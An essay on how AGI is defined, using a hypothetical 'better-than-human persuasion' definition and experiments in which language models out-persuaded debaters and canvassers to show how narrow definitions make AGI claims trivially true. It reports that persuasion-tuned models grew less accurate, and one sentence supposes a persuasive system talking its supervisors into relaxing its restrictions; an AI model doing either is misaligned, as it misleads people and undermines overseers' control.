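# Definitions of general intelligence, and how a narrow definition can make an AGI claim trivially true

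## What a definition of general intelligence must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with broad ability at or above some human level, unlike programs that do one thing, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Researchers and companies roughly agree on this, but they disagree about how broad the ability has to be and which human level it has to reach, so they also disagree about whether AGI is decades away or already here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AGI's arrival, treats AGI as "a family of related concepts" and attributes much of the apparent dispute over dates to differences of definition.

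### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 conference paper, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud, a University of Maryland researcher who was worried about future arms races. He meant systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that could serve in nearly any industrial or military role that otherwise needs a human mind. He cared whether they could replace people in jobs such as running a mine or planning a battle, not whether they were conscious. He wrote that computers already replaced brains in many lines of work, but that "a general replacement for the human brain" had always been missing.

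Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. The term spread through Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who around 2002 needed a title for a book on ambitious AI projects that he was editing with Cassio Pennachin. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that he dropped his working title, "Real AI", because narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel found it a little flat but used it, and he learned of Gubrud's paper only after the book was out. A workshop followed in 2006 and a yearly conference from 2008.

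According to Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the editors passed over the rival term "strong AI" partly because its opposite, "weak AI", is an odd name for something like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Philosophers were also already using "strong AI" for a claim about machines having minds. Goertzel acknowledges that "AGI" has faults too, since no real system will ever be totally general and nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

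In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that "AGI" caught on among researchers who thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks, such as games, and had lost sight of the field's original aim. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, heard the term as an insult to everybody else, and she points out that some of the "narrow" work later helped the whole field. The term began as a complaint that AI research was too narrow, and such a complaint doesn't need an exact definition of general intelligence as long as every existing system falls far short of it.

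People now use the term AGI for much more, including fundraising, contracts, policy and public warnings. AI companies raise capital on the promise of AGI, and a clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft tied the two companies' rights to its arrival until a fixed term replaced the clause, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026). Mitchell adds that government policies that mention AGI could apply differently depending on the definition. METR's *AGI*, a short overview from an organisation that tests AI systems, lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control among the dangers of AGI.

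### Six choices

A definition of AGI has to specify the tasks, the comparison group, the threshold, the aggregation rule, the test conditions and the judge. Many definitions omit some of these, which leaves the choice to whoever applies the definition.

The tasks used to define general intelligence have changed. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight. The "coffee test", usually credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asks a machine to walk into a stranger's house and make coffee. Mitchell told Scientific American that as robots kept struggling with laundry and doorknobs, the common definitions narrowed from physical and cognitive tasks to cognitive tasks alone, and then to what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. A chatbot with no body therefore fails Wozniak's test but may do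 very well under a definition limited to computer tasks.

A definition must also specify which people the system is compared with. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that "human" in the companies' definitions could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. The choice matters a great deal in programming. Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has compared the coding ability of its model Claude with that of the firm's top engineers. A random adult would have been a much easier standard to meet, since most adults cannot program at all. A few definitions do not compare systems with people, such as the one by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which concerns an agent's ability to achieve goals across many environments.

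The threshold is the score a system must reach to count as AGI under a given definition. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for instance, proposed a scale that runs from matching an unskilled person to outperforming everyone. Even the lowest level has "AGI" in its name, so a reader who reserves the term for a higher level will disagree that a system at the lowest level is AGI.

A definition of general intelligence must specify an aggregation rule, which determines how scores on different abilities are combined. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 on language, 90 on mathematics, 85 on general knowledge and 10 on long-term memory, and the pass mark is 60. It passes if the rule uses the average, which is 70, but fails if every ability must reach the mark. The choice of rule matters most when a system's capability profile is jagged, meaning far above human level in some areas and far below in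 others. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, describes one scheme that grades generality by minimum performance across tasks and another based on the number and variety of tasks a system masters. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores AI on ten areas of human cognition, acknowledges that its results depend on the choice of tasks and weights.

Test conditions include the time allowed, the tools, the number of attempts and the harness, which is the software around a model that controls what it can remember and use during a test. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was tested on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.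 Both scores are valid, but under a definition with a threshold of, say, 90%, the model would count as AGI only with the second harness, and few definitions mention the harness.

Finally, a definition must specify who decides whether a system meets it. That same month Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". The AGI Society observes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. The old Microsoft contract was stricter, since it required independent experts to check OpenAI's declaration. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues that the author of a criterion deserves as much scrutiny as its content. A criterion whose author profits from the verdict has the same weakness as a safety standard that a regulated firm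 writes for itself, though this doesn't make the criterion false.

### How much a common phrase leaves open

Aguilera Briones finds at least three unstated parameters in the definition "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. Of the six choices a definition must make, the phrase specifies the threshold, partly specifies the tasks and the comparison group, and leaves the other three open.

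The table compares it with a more careful definition. Ethan Mollick, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post about a new Anthropic model in his newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that a person can do with a computer. He adds that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most whole jobs.

| Choice | "Better than the average human at cognitive tasks" | One Useful Thing |
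|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Cognitive ones, with no list | Intellectual tasks on a computer, with stated exclusions |
| Comparison group | The average human, in one of several senses | Human experts |
| Threshold | Better than that average, by any margin | As good as most of the experts |
| Aggregation rule | Open | Most of the tasks |
| Test conditions | Open | Open |
| Who decides | Open | Open; Mollick goes by his own trials |

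"The average human" is the most misleading part of the phrase, because it looks like a measurement. The average adult in the world would score zero at translating a contract from Finnish, so a program that gets a few sentences right is already better than the average human. If the average covers only people who translate Finnish for a living, the same program falls far below it. And when most people score nothing and a few score very highly, the mean is higher than most people's scores, so a system can beat the typical person and still fall short of the mean.

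The plural "tasks" causes as much trouble. If it means "some tasks", the phrase covers software that nobody regards as AGI. Fletcher and Khan mention Excel and Google's search engine, which has long been better than any single person at recalling facts. If it means "all tasks", one failure would disqualify a system that is otherwise far ahead of us. Most people who use the phrase presumably mean something in between, but they seldom say what.

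*The Relativity of AGI* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that "human-level" can never define general intelligence. There is no agreed set of tasks, no agreed way to combine abilities and no fixed budget of resources. People are not fully general either, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that computers do easily. The paper concludes that "human-level" is only a "sociological comparison". That seems right if one wants a mathematical property, but a comparison is enough for most practical purposes, provided that someone specifies the tasks, the people, the pass mark and the other conditions before the test begins.

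### Tests as evidence and tests as definitions

A definition that fixes all six choices is an operational definition, which replaces a concept with a procedure for testing it. The procedure specifies which test to give to which system under which conditions, how to combine the scores, and who reads off the result. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes a famous example that the psychologist Edwin Boring gave in 1923: "Intelligence is what the tests test." In 1950, Alan Turing similarly replaced the question of whether machines can think with a conversation game.

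Defining intelligence by a test lets people who disagree about what intelligence is still agree on a score. Boring knew that his definition was narrow, and defended it as the only starting point for a rigorous discussion of the tests. But the test may have little to do with what anyone meant by "intelligence".

Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A mathematics exam in difficult English has poor construct validity if half the class fails because of the English. Mitchell's example for AI is the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass. A person who scores well can usually do many other things that lawyers do, but a machine with the same score may be repeating material from its training data, so the score alone does not show whether it could do the rest of the work.

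One short exam can indicate a wide range of a person's abilities because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Many psychologists explain this pattern by a single underlying factor, "g", though others, including the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan, reject that explanation. Whatever its cause, we can't assume that this human pattern holds for a machine with a very different history of learning. The same exam may therefore have good construct validity for law graduates but poor validity for a language model. *A Definition of AGI* says that automatic tests in particular cover their target inadequately by default.

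All this assumes that the test is evidence of an ability, and evidence can mislead. A doctor who treats a thermometer reading as evidence of fever waits and measures again if the patient has just drunk hot tea. If she defined fever as a reading above 38 degrees, a patient whose reading passed 38 because of the tea would have a fever by definition. Similarly, if general intelligence were defined as mastery of chess, Deep Blue would count as generally intelligent even though it could do nothing else. Somebody who treated mastery of chess only as evidence could conclude from Deep Blue's other limitations that it was poor evidence.

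Persuasion is another example. METR cites research in which text from language models persuaded people better than text by humans. This result is evidence about one ability, and it leaves open what else the system can do. If AGI meant "better than people at persuasion", the result would establish that the system is AGI, and no later discovery about what it cannot do would count against that claim.

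Treating tests as evidence lets a determined sceptic explain away every test a machine passes. Aguilera Briones draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who held that people keep disputing certain concepts however much evidence comes in, because the words for them express approval as well as describe. "Intelligence" has at least some of those features. Both sides can partly remedy this by stating their criteria before the results are in. A critic who doubts a score because test questions leaked deserves more trust if they raised that concern before the scores came out, as does a company that published its pass mark before the test.

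## Persuasion as the test, and what AI systems have achieved

The persuasion example from the previous section in effect defines AGI as a system that persuades people better than people do. Nobody appears to have proposed this definition seriously, but persuasion is a useful example because it seems to take so much intelligence. A persuader has to work out what somebody believes, find arguments that bear on it, and answer objections on the spot. Turing's conversation game is a kind of persuasion contest, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. Researchers have also run large experiments on AI persuasion, so we can check whether existing systems would meet the definition.

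The closest thing to it in the research literature is probably *PerSo* (2026), which treats persuasion as evidence of social intelligence. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike associated social intelligence with understanding people and acting wisely in human relationships. *PerSo* accordingly scores language models on predicting how a person who already holds some view will respond to a message, and on choosing the reply that will persuade that person. A model with a high score would be good at understanding and influencing people, but it might not be able to keep accounts or learn an unfamiliar game.

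Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has also treated persuasion and general intelligence as two things. In October 2023 he posted that he expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes (Lee, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, 2023). If general intelligence were nothing more than persuasiveness, neither could arrive before the other. Altman's remark compares two superhuman levels, so we can't tell from it which ability he expected to reach the ordinary human level first. According to the summary of an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, accidental persuasion by AI concerns him more than an intentional takeover.

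### Earlier contests

An early system, IBM's Project Debater, could not match the rhetorical performance of professional debaters, according to *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Slonim and colleagues had described the system in *Nature* in 2021. Salvi and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 in 2025, and Schoenegger and colleagues, who offered their human persuaders a cash incentive, suggested that language models could approach or surpass the persuasiveness of online crowd workers. These workers do small paid tasks over the internet and were weaker opponents than the professional debaters.

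Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a meta-analysis that pooled seven studies from 2023 to 2025 and found AI about as persuasive as humans on average. The results varied a great deal with the model, the topic, and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. Tadepalli also describes a study in which AI talked with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and shifted their views several times as much as typical political advertising does.

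In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested which methods make language models more persuasive, using 19 models, 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Telling a model to supply a lot of information worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from roughly 80% to 60% when researchers told it to deliver facts rather than, say, tell stories or appeal to morals.

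None of this showed whether AI could beat skilled persuaders. A random crowd worker may never have tried to change a stranger's mind about the state pension, and has little reason to try hard.

### Four experiments against skilled people

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The team came from Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. The experiments comprised 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. The team preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting data, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

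In the first three experiments, participants answered three questions about a British policy stance, such as keeping the monarchy or admitting more immigrants, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was their starting attitude. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a text conversation with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed a neutral, non-political topic. Conversations ran for two to ten turns and typically took 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or a machine. Afterwards, the participants answered the same three questions again.

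The persuasive effect is the difference in final attitudes between people who talked to a persuader and people in the control group, statistically adjusted for each person's initial attitude, the issue they discussed and how many such conversations they had already had. An effect of 8 points means people ended up 8 points closer to the stance, on the 100-point scale, than they would have after small talk. The control group is needed because people's answers can shift slightly when they answer the same questions twice, whoever they have talked to.

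The researchers recruited four kinds of human persuader. The random laypeople were crowd workers who together resembled the British population. The tournament winners came from a separate three-week contest in which 1,154 such workers held 9,475 conversations and the most persuasive advanced to the next round. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

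| Human persuaders | Pay and prizes | Preparation | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8 more per conversation | Four days' notice; 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000 | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
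| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; prizes of up to £1,000; about £8.50 more per conversation | 21 days' notice; eight paid hours of research; five practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The bonus for each conversation depended on how well the person did relative to AI, so the debaters and tournament winners had a financial reason to beat it. The debaters also voted on which policy stances everybody would argue. It's hard to think of much more the researchers could have done to help them within a text chat, and AI still shifted people's views about 50% further than they did.

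Hackenburg and colleagues report the gap between AI and the debaters as both 4.6 and 6.0 points because they measured the debaters against two different averages for AI. The 4.6 figure uses AI's average over the first three experiments, about 12.9 points. The 6.0 figure uses only the AI conversations from the first experiment, the one in which the debaters took part, where AI's effect works out at about 14.3 points. The 4.6 figure is convenient for comparing all the human groups with a single AI score. For the debaters, 6.0 seems fairer, since it compares persuaders whom the software assigned at random to participants in the same experiment.

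Some people could be much more persuasive than the average, so the researchers also estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. The best reached 9.9 points, 4.0 below AI's average in those experiments. The researchers adjusted extreme individual results towards the group's average, as is usual when there are few conversations per person, but they reached the same conclusion without that adjustment. AI was also ahead on all ten policy issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

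Its lead was larger among people who initially leaned against the stance. It was 8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of starting attitudes and 3.7 points for those three quarters of the way up. This difference may be due more to the scale than to the persuader's skill, because people who already agree have less room to move up the scale.

### Real money

People can say they have changed their minds without acting on it, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants received a bonus of £1 and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI persuader or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers' firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, instructed to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

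People who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more of their bonus than the control group, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. In the first version of the paper, these figures were 17.2 and 6.4. The AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the average gift among those who gave.

Participants also rated their partners on seven things that might lead someone to donate, including emotional appeal and help making a concrete plan to give. They rated the AI higher on all seven, although its instructions covered only one. This counts somewhat against the idea that AI merely recites facts. But a pound just earned from a survey is easy to give away, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to a large or regular donation, or to a vote.

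### Where the lead comes from

The human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI's averaged 294 words and began almost immediately. The second experiment tested how much of the AI's lead came from this difference in output by training the humans and slowing the AI down.

The researchers invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which is small enough to be chance, and AI stayed 4.1 points ahead.

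The constrained version of the AI had to write at the debaters' pace, with a target of 51 words and 92 seconds per message. Models are bad at hitting a word count, so the researchers adjusted each model's target daily to bring its overall average back to 51. Under these conditions, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

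Hackenburg and colleagues think the explanation is information. The unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the constrained one made about 12. Across the groups of humans and versions of AI, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers took the number of claims into account, whether the persuader was a human or an AI made no clear difference. People who talked to the constrained AI also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, by about 12 points each, while their sense of being understood fell by only about 7.

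The claims don't have to be true to persuade people. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. Someone with 15 minutes and no search engine presumably can't check 37 claims, and may be impressed that there are so many.

The evidence that output matters is stronger than the evidence that claims do. The constraint made the AI's messages shorter and slower and also reduced the number of claims, so the experiment can't separate these causes, and the link between claims and persuasion is only a correlation. The debaters' numbers also don't fit the theory perfectly. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 and only tied with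 them. The debaters may have been more persuasive per claim, although the researchers' test for such a difference was inconclusive.

The AI's advantage seems to be largely that it can write more than five times as much in almost no time. Whether that should count as being better at persuasion depends on what one wants to know. For anyone worried about elections, the unconstrained result is the relevant one, because a voter talking to a chatbot gets the fast, long replies. Nobody could detect a difference when length and speed were constrained, and that result is more informative about whether AI understands people better than a champion debater does, or chooses its arguments more cleverly.

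### How long it lasts, and who will listen

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points just after the conversation to 1.9 points, typically five to ten months later. The humans' effects had also largely faded, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. AI's remaining lead over the human persuaders was therefore at most 1.9 points, unless the humans' effect had become negative. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, so it deserves a little less trust than the main results. Still, a change of mind that mostly disappears within a year is much less impressive than the headline figure suggests.

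The experiments also covered only text. Debaters and canvassers normally speak to people, often face to face, where tone and rapport may help them. Other studies have found that video is only slightly more persuasive than text, so this advantage may be smaller than one would guess, but nobody has run this contest in person. The software disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the humans' messages, although a human campaigner outside the experiment can paste in a prepared paragraph. It also stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply.

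All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. A trusted friend, a family doctor or a priest has an advantage that a debater or chatbot can't acquire in 14 minutes, and we can't tell from these results how AI would do against them.

Finally, the participants were paid to stay in the conversation, and hardly anyone outside a study is. Tadepalli reports that when one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections sent chatbot messages to voters, only 1.7% of the voters replied. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese summary of a news feature in *Science*, reports that in another attempt, 73 out of 8,000 people (0.9%) were willing to talk politics with an AI.

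Tadepalli concludes that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world. His evidence from the election result is weaker than his evidence from response rates. He argues that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and that the polls still underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. But AI-generated advertisements are different from conversations with an AI, and polls miss for many reasons. The low response rates support the more modest conclusion that AI is very good at persuading people who have agreed to listen but has no special ability to get people to listen in the first place. Human canvassers have the same problem, although they can visit people at home.

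### One skill, several verdicts

The persuasion definition covers a single skill but doesn't give a single answer, because "persuades people better than people do" still leaves all six choices from the previous section at least partly open.

AI has so far been ahead of every comparison group tested, though the size of its lead depends on the group. In ordinary text conversation, it is more persuasive than random adults, selected adults, professionals, champions and the best individual in the sample. If the definition requires AI to be more persuasive than the people the listener trusts most, we have no results.

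The threshold matters more. "Better" could mean any reliable lead, and AI has one over every group. Many people would want a larger lead before using a word like "superhuman". *my brush with superhuman persuasion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the phrase is loosely defined and means different things to different people. If it means at least twice as persuasive as people, AI passes against the random laypeople, since its effect of 12.9 points is 2.7 times theirs. It fails against the debaters, where the ratio is about 1.6, and against the tournament winners and the canvassers, where the ratio is between 1.7 and 1.9. On donations, AI passes against the canvassers, with about three times their effect.

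Test conditions can change the verdict. AI beats coached champions when it is allowed to write as much as it likes, but ties with them when it isn't. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results definitive for text-based persuasion and describes the limits on length and speed as "artificial constraints". Clark co-founded Anthropic, which made two of the six models, but his description is reasonable if the question is what these systems can do in use. It is less reasonable if the question is about intelligence, since we don't usually conclude that one person is cleverer than another because they type faster. The definition doesn't mention typing speed, so whoever applies it can pick the condition that gives the answer they prefer.

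The date of measurement is also a test condition, and it is easy to overlook. AI clearly beats the debaters under a definition that counts attitudes at the end of the chat. If the definition instead counts attitudes most of a year later, the total effect is 1.9 points, and there is no detectable effect on donations.

Persuasion also covers different tasks, such as changing someone's rating of a policy, getting them to hand over 20 pence, or talking them out of a marriage. The experiments cover only the first two. A definition that includes selling a house, settling a strike or winning over a jury in person goes well beyond what these experiments tested.

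The aggregation rule matters less than usual, because AI's lead is fairly even. AI passes whether the rule uses the average over the ten policy issues or requires a win on every one. It would narrowly fail a stricter rule that required a statistically clear lead in every subgroup of listeners, since its lead was clear in 46 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined. However, the attitude results average over several models, whereas the definition applies to "a system", so strictly speaking one would have to judge each model separately.

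Hackenburg and colleagues are better placed to judge whether AI has passed a persuasion test than a company announcing its own success, because they have no model to sell and chose their measurements before they saw the data. They claim only that AI was the more capable persuader in text conversation, and they don't say that this would establish AGI. But someone who had adopted the persuasion definition could use their main result, without changing any figures, to announce that AGI arrived in the spring of 2026.

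## Why a narrow definition makes an AGI claim trivially true

The announcement that AGI arrived in the spring of 2026 would be harmless if people took it only as a new name for a result they already knew. But people usually draw further conclusions from a claim like this, and the whole argument goes:

1. AGI means a system that persuades people better than people do.
2. Some AI systems persuade people better than people do.
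3. So AGI exists.
4. AGI will automate most jobs, and people may lose control of it.
5. So a system exists that will automate most jobs, and people may lose control of it.

Step 3 is trivially true because it follows directly from a definition and a fact that hardly anybody disputes, at least for text conversation. Many people believe step 4, but they believe it about systems with broad ability, which could do accounts, write software, plan months ahead and cope with surprises. So "AGI" has different meanings in steps 3 and 4, but step 5 follows only if the meaning stays the same. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation.

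The mistake is easy to see when the word "AGI" is replaced with its definition. Step 4 then becomes "a system that persuades people better than people do will automate most jobs", which is far from obvious and would need its own argument. Some conclusions still hold after the replacement. A very persuasive system could help fraudsters and political campaigns, and it might talk its supervisors into relaxing its restrictions. But these worries follow from the persuasion results alone, and calling the system AGI doesn't strengthen them.

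### New meaning, old feelings

This misleads people because a word's associations change more slowly than its definition. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson introduced the term "persuasive definition" for a definition that gives a familiar word a new meaning but keeps its emotional force. One of his examples was "culture". If people admire anyone they call cultured, a speaker who says that true culture is imaginative sensitivity can redirect that admiration without giving a reason.

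Stevenson's term "persuasive definition" describes the effect a definition has on its audience and is unrelated to the persuasion test. A definition of AGI as skill at chess could be just as persuasive in his sense. "AGI" is an especially tempting word to redefine because people associate it with enormous wealth and human extinction. Someone who redefines it as skill in text conversation keeps those associations, and may not intend to mislead anyone.

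The computer scientist Andrew Ng describes a real case in his letter *The Easiest Way to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence*. Suppose researchers define a robot as self-aware if it can recognise itself in a mirror. The test seems natural, and it isn't very hard to build a robot that passes. About ten years before Ng wrote, many news outlets reported that a robot had passed a mirror test and was therefore self-aware. Ng worries that readers who don't know the narrow definition will think the machine is self-aware in the usual sense.

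Ng sees the same danger with AGI, which he takes to mean AI that can carry out any intellectual task a human can. That standard is so high that people are tempted to lower it, and he says redefining the term might be the easiest way to achieve AGI. He thinks a careful new definition with wide agreement could give the field a clear milestone. The harm comes when the audience doesn't know the definition has changed. A company that announced "better-than-human persuasion in text chats" would make the same factual claim as one that announced AGI under the persuasion definition, but far fewer people would change their careers because of it.

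### How much a pass is worth

Someone who treats the persuasion test as evidence of AGI, rather than as its definition, can ask how strong that evidence is. The numbers in this example are invented. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, 100 of which have broad ability, so a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being general. Suppose that 95% of the general systems pass the persuasion test, and so do 60% of the others. Then 95 general systems and 540 others pass, and the probability that a system that passed is general is:

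$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.60} = \frac{0.095}{0.635} \approx 15\%$$

Passing raises the probability that a system is general from 10% to only about 15%, because many systems without broad ability also pass. A failure would be more informative, because only five general systems fail, compared with 360 of the others. The probability that a system is general drops to about 1.4% if it fails.

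If we define AGI as passing the test, the probability that a system that passed is AGI becomes 100%. This definition includes the 540 systems that passed but lack broad ability, and it excludes the five general systems that failed. The systems are no more capable than before, and we have stopped asking whether they have broad ability, which the test was meant to help us judge.

The 60% matters most here. A pass would raise the probability to 90% only if no more than about 1% of systems without broad ability could pass. So two people who disagree about what a pass shows can look for systems that persuade well and do little else. If such systems are common, a pass is weak evidence of broad ability.

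### Why one exam tells us so much about people

Employers and universities often rely on short exams, with good reason. Krakauer (2026) summarises the research behind this practice in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The common factor known as g typically accounts for 40–60% of the differences in people's scores on a varied set of mental tests. Estimates of g from different sets of tests correlate at above 0.95, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The choice of test therefore matters surprisingly little for estimating g.

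Krakauer then looked for a similar factor in machines, treating language models as the test takers. He collected the published scores of 39 models, released from 2019 to 2025, on 14 benchmarks. More than half of the possible scores were missing, so his main analysis uses 19 models and five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others, and a single common factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores. This is partly because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure dropped to 77%, which is still higher than the usual figure for people.

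The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to a change over time. The common factor accounted for 92% of the differences among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released over the following six months. Krakauer suggests that AI companies had all been following the same recipe of larger models and more data, and then began to specialise. That may be right, but seven models per period is very few. Correlations can also weaken when scores approach the maximum, because the remaining differences are mostly noise. A further drop to 64% after September 2024 is based on only four models and four benchmarks. No second factor reached statistical significance in any analysis large enough to test for one.

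Krakauer also argues that beneath the common factor there are trade-offs, where models that are better at one thing are worse at another. After he subtracted the common factor, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because with five benchmarks the subtraction alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever the models are like. The benchmarks contribute almost equally to the common factor, so subtracting it is close to subtracting each model's average, which leaves five scores per model that must add up to roughly zero.

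So the models' scores correlate at least as closely as people's do, which seems to support judging a machine by one test. But the five benchmarks cover a small range of abilities. All are written problems with answers that are easy to mark, and none involves persuading anyone, remembering a client for a year or repairing a boiler. Krakauer also notes that AI companies optimise their models for known benchmarks.

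A correlation also reflects rank, not level of ability. Suppose ten models all persuade better than almost any human but run a shop worse than almost any human. If the most persuasive model is also the least bad shopkeeper, the second most persuasive is the second least bad, and so on, the ranks match perfectly even though all ten would bankrupt the shop. With people, we know from long experience which levels of ability go together. Someone who can argue a tax case can almost certainly also count change, remember yesterday and learn a card game. We have no such experience with a new kind of machine.

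The common factor also limits how much evidence a long list of passes provides. In the invented example, passing ten tests like the persuasion test would raise the probability of broad ability from 10% to about 92% if the tests were independent, so that passing one made a system without broad ability no more likely to pass the next. If such systems tend to pass or fail the tests together, the later passes add little evidence to the first, and the probability stays much closer to 15%.

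### Chess, and a formula that counts everything

Skill at chess is better evidence of general intelligence in a person than in a machine. A person has to concentrate, plan and learn for years to play well. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) observes that computers have largely reduced chess to brute-force search, which means examining enormous numbers of possible moves. If AGI were defined by skill at chess, it would have arrived in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov, even though Deep Blue could only play chess.

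Legg and Hutter wanted a measure that would not make this mistake. They reviewed psychologists' definitions and concluded that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned this into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
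- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. It could be as simple as noughts and crosses or as complicated as a job.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed reference machine.
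- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Sigma$ means that we add up the weighted rewards from all the environments, and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is the result, the agent's intelligence.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight because intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. For example, most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

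Deep Blue gets a very low score from this formula. Its expected reward is high only in chess, which has a tiny weight, and low in every other environment.

A narrow definition amounts to a different choice of weights. If we write $w_\mu$ for whatever weight a definition gives to an environment, the general form is:

$$\Upsilon_w(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} w_\mu V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

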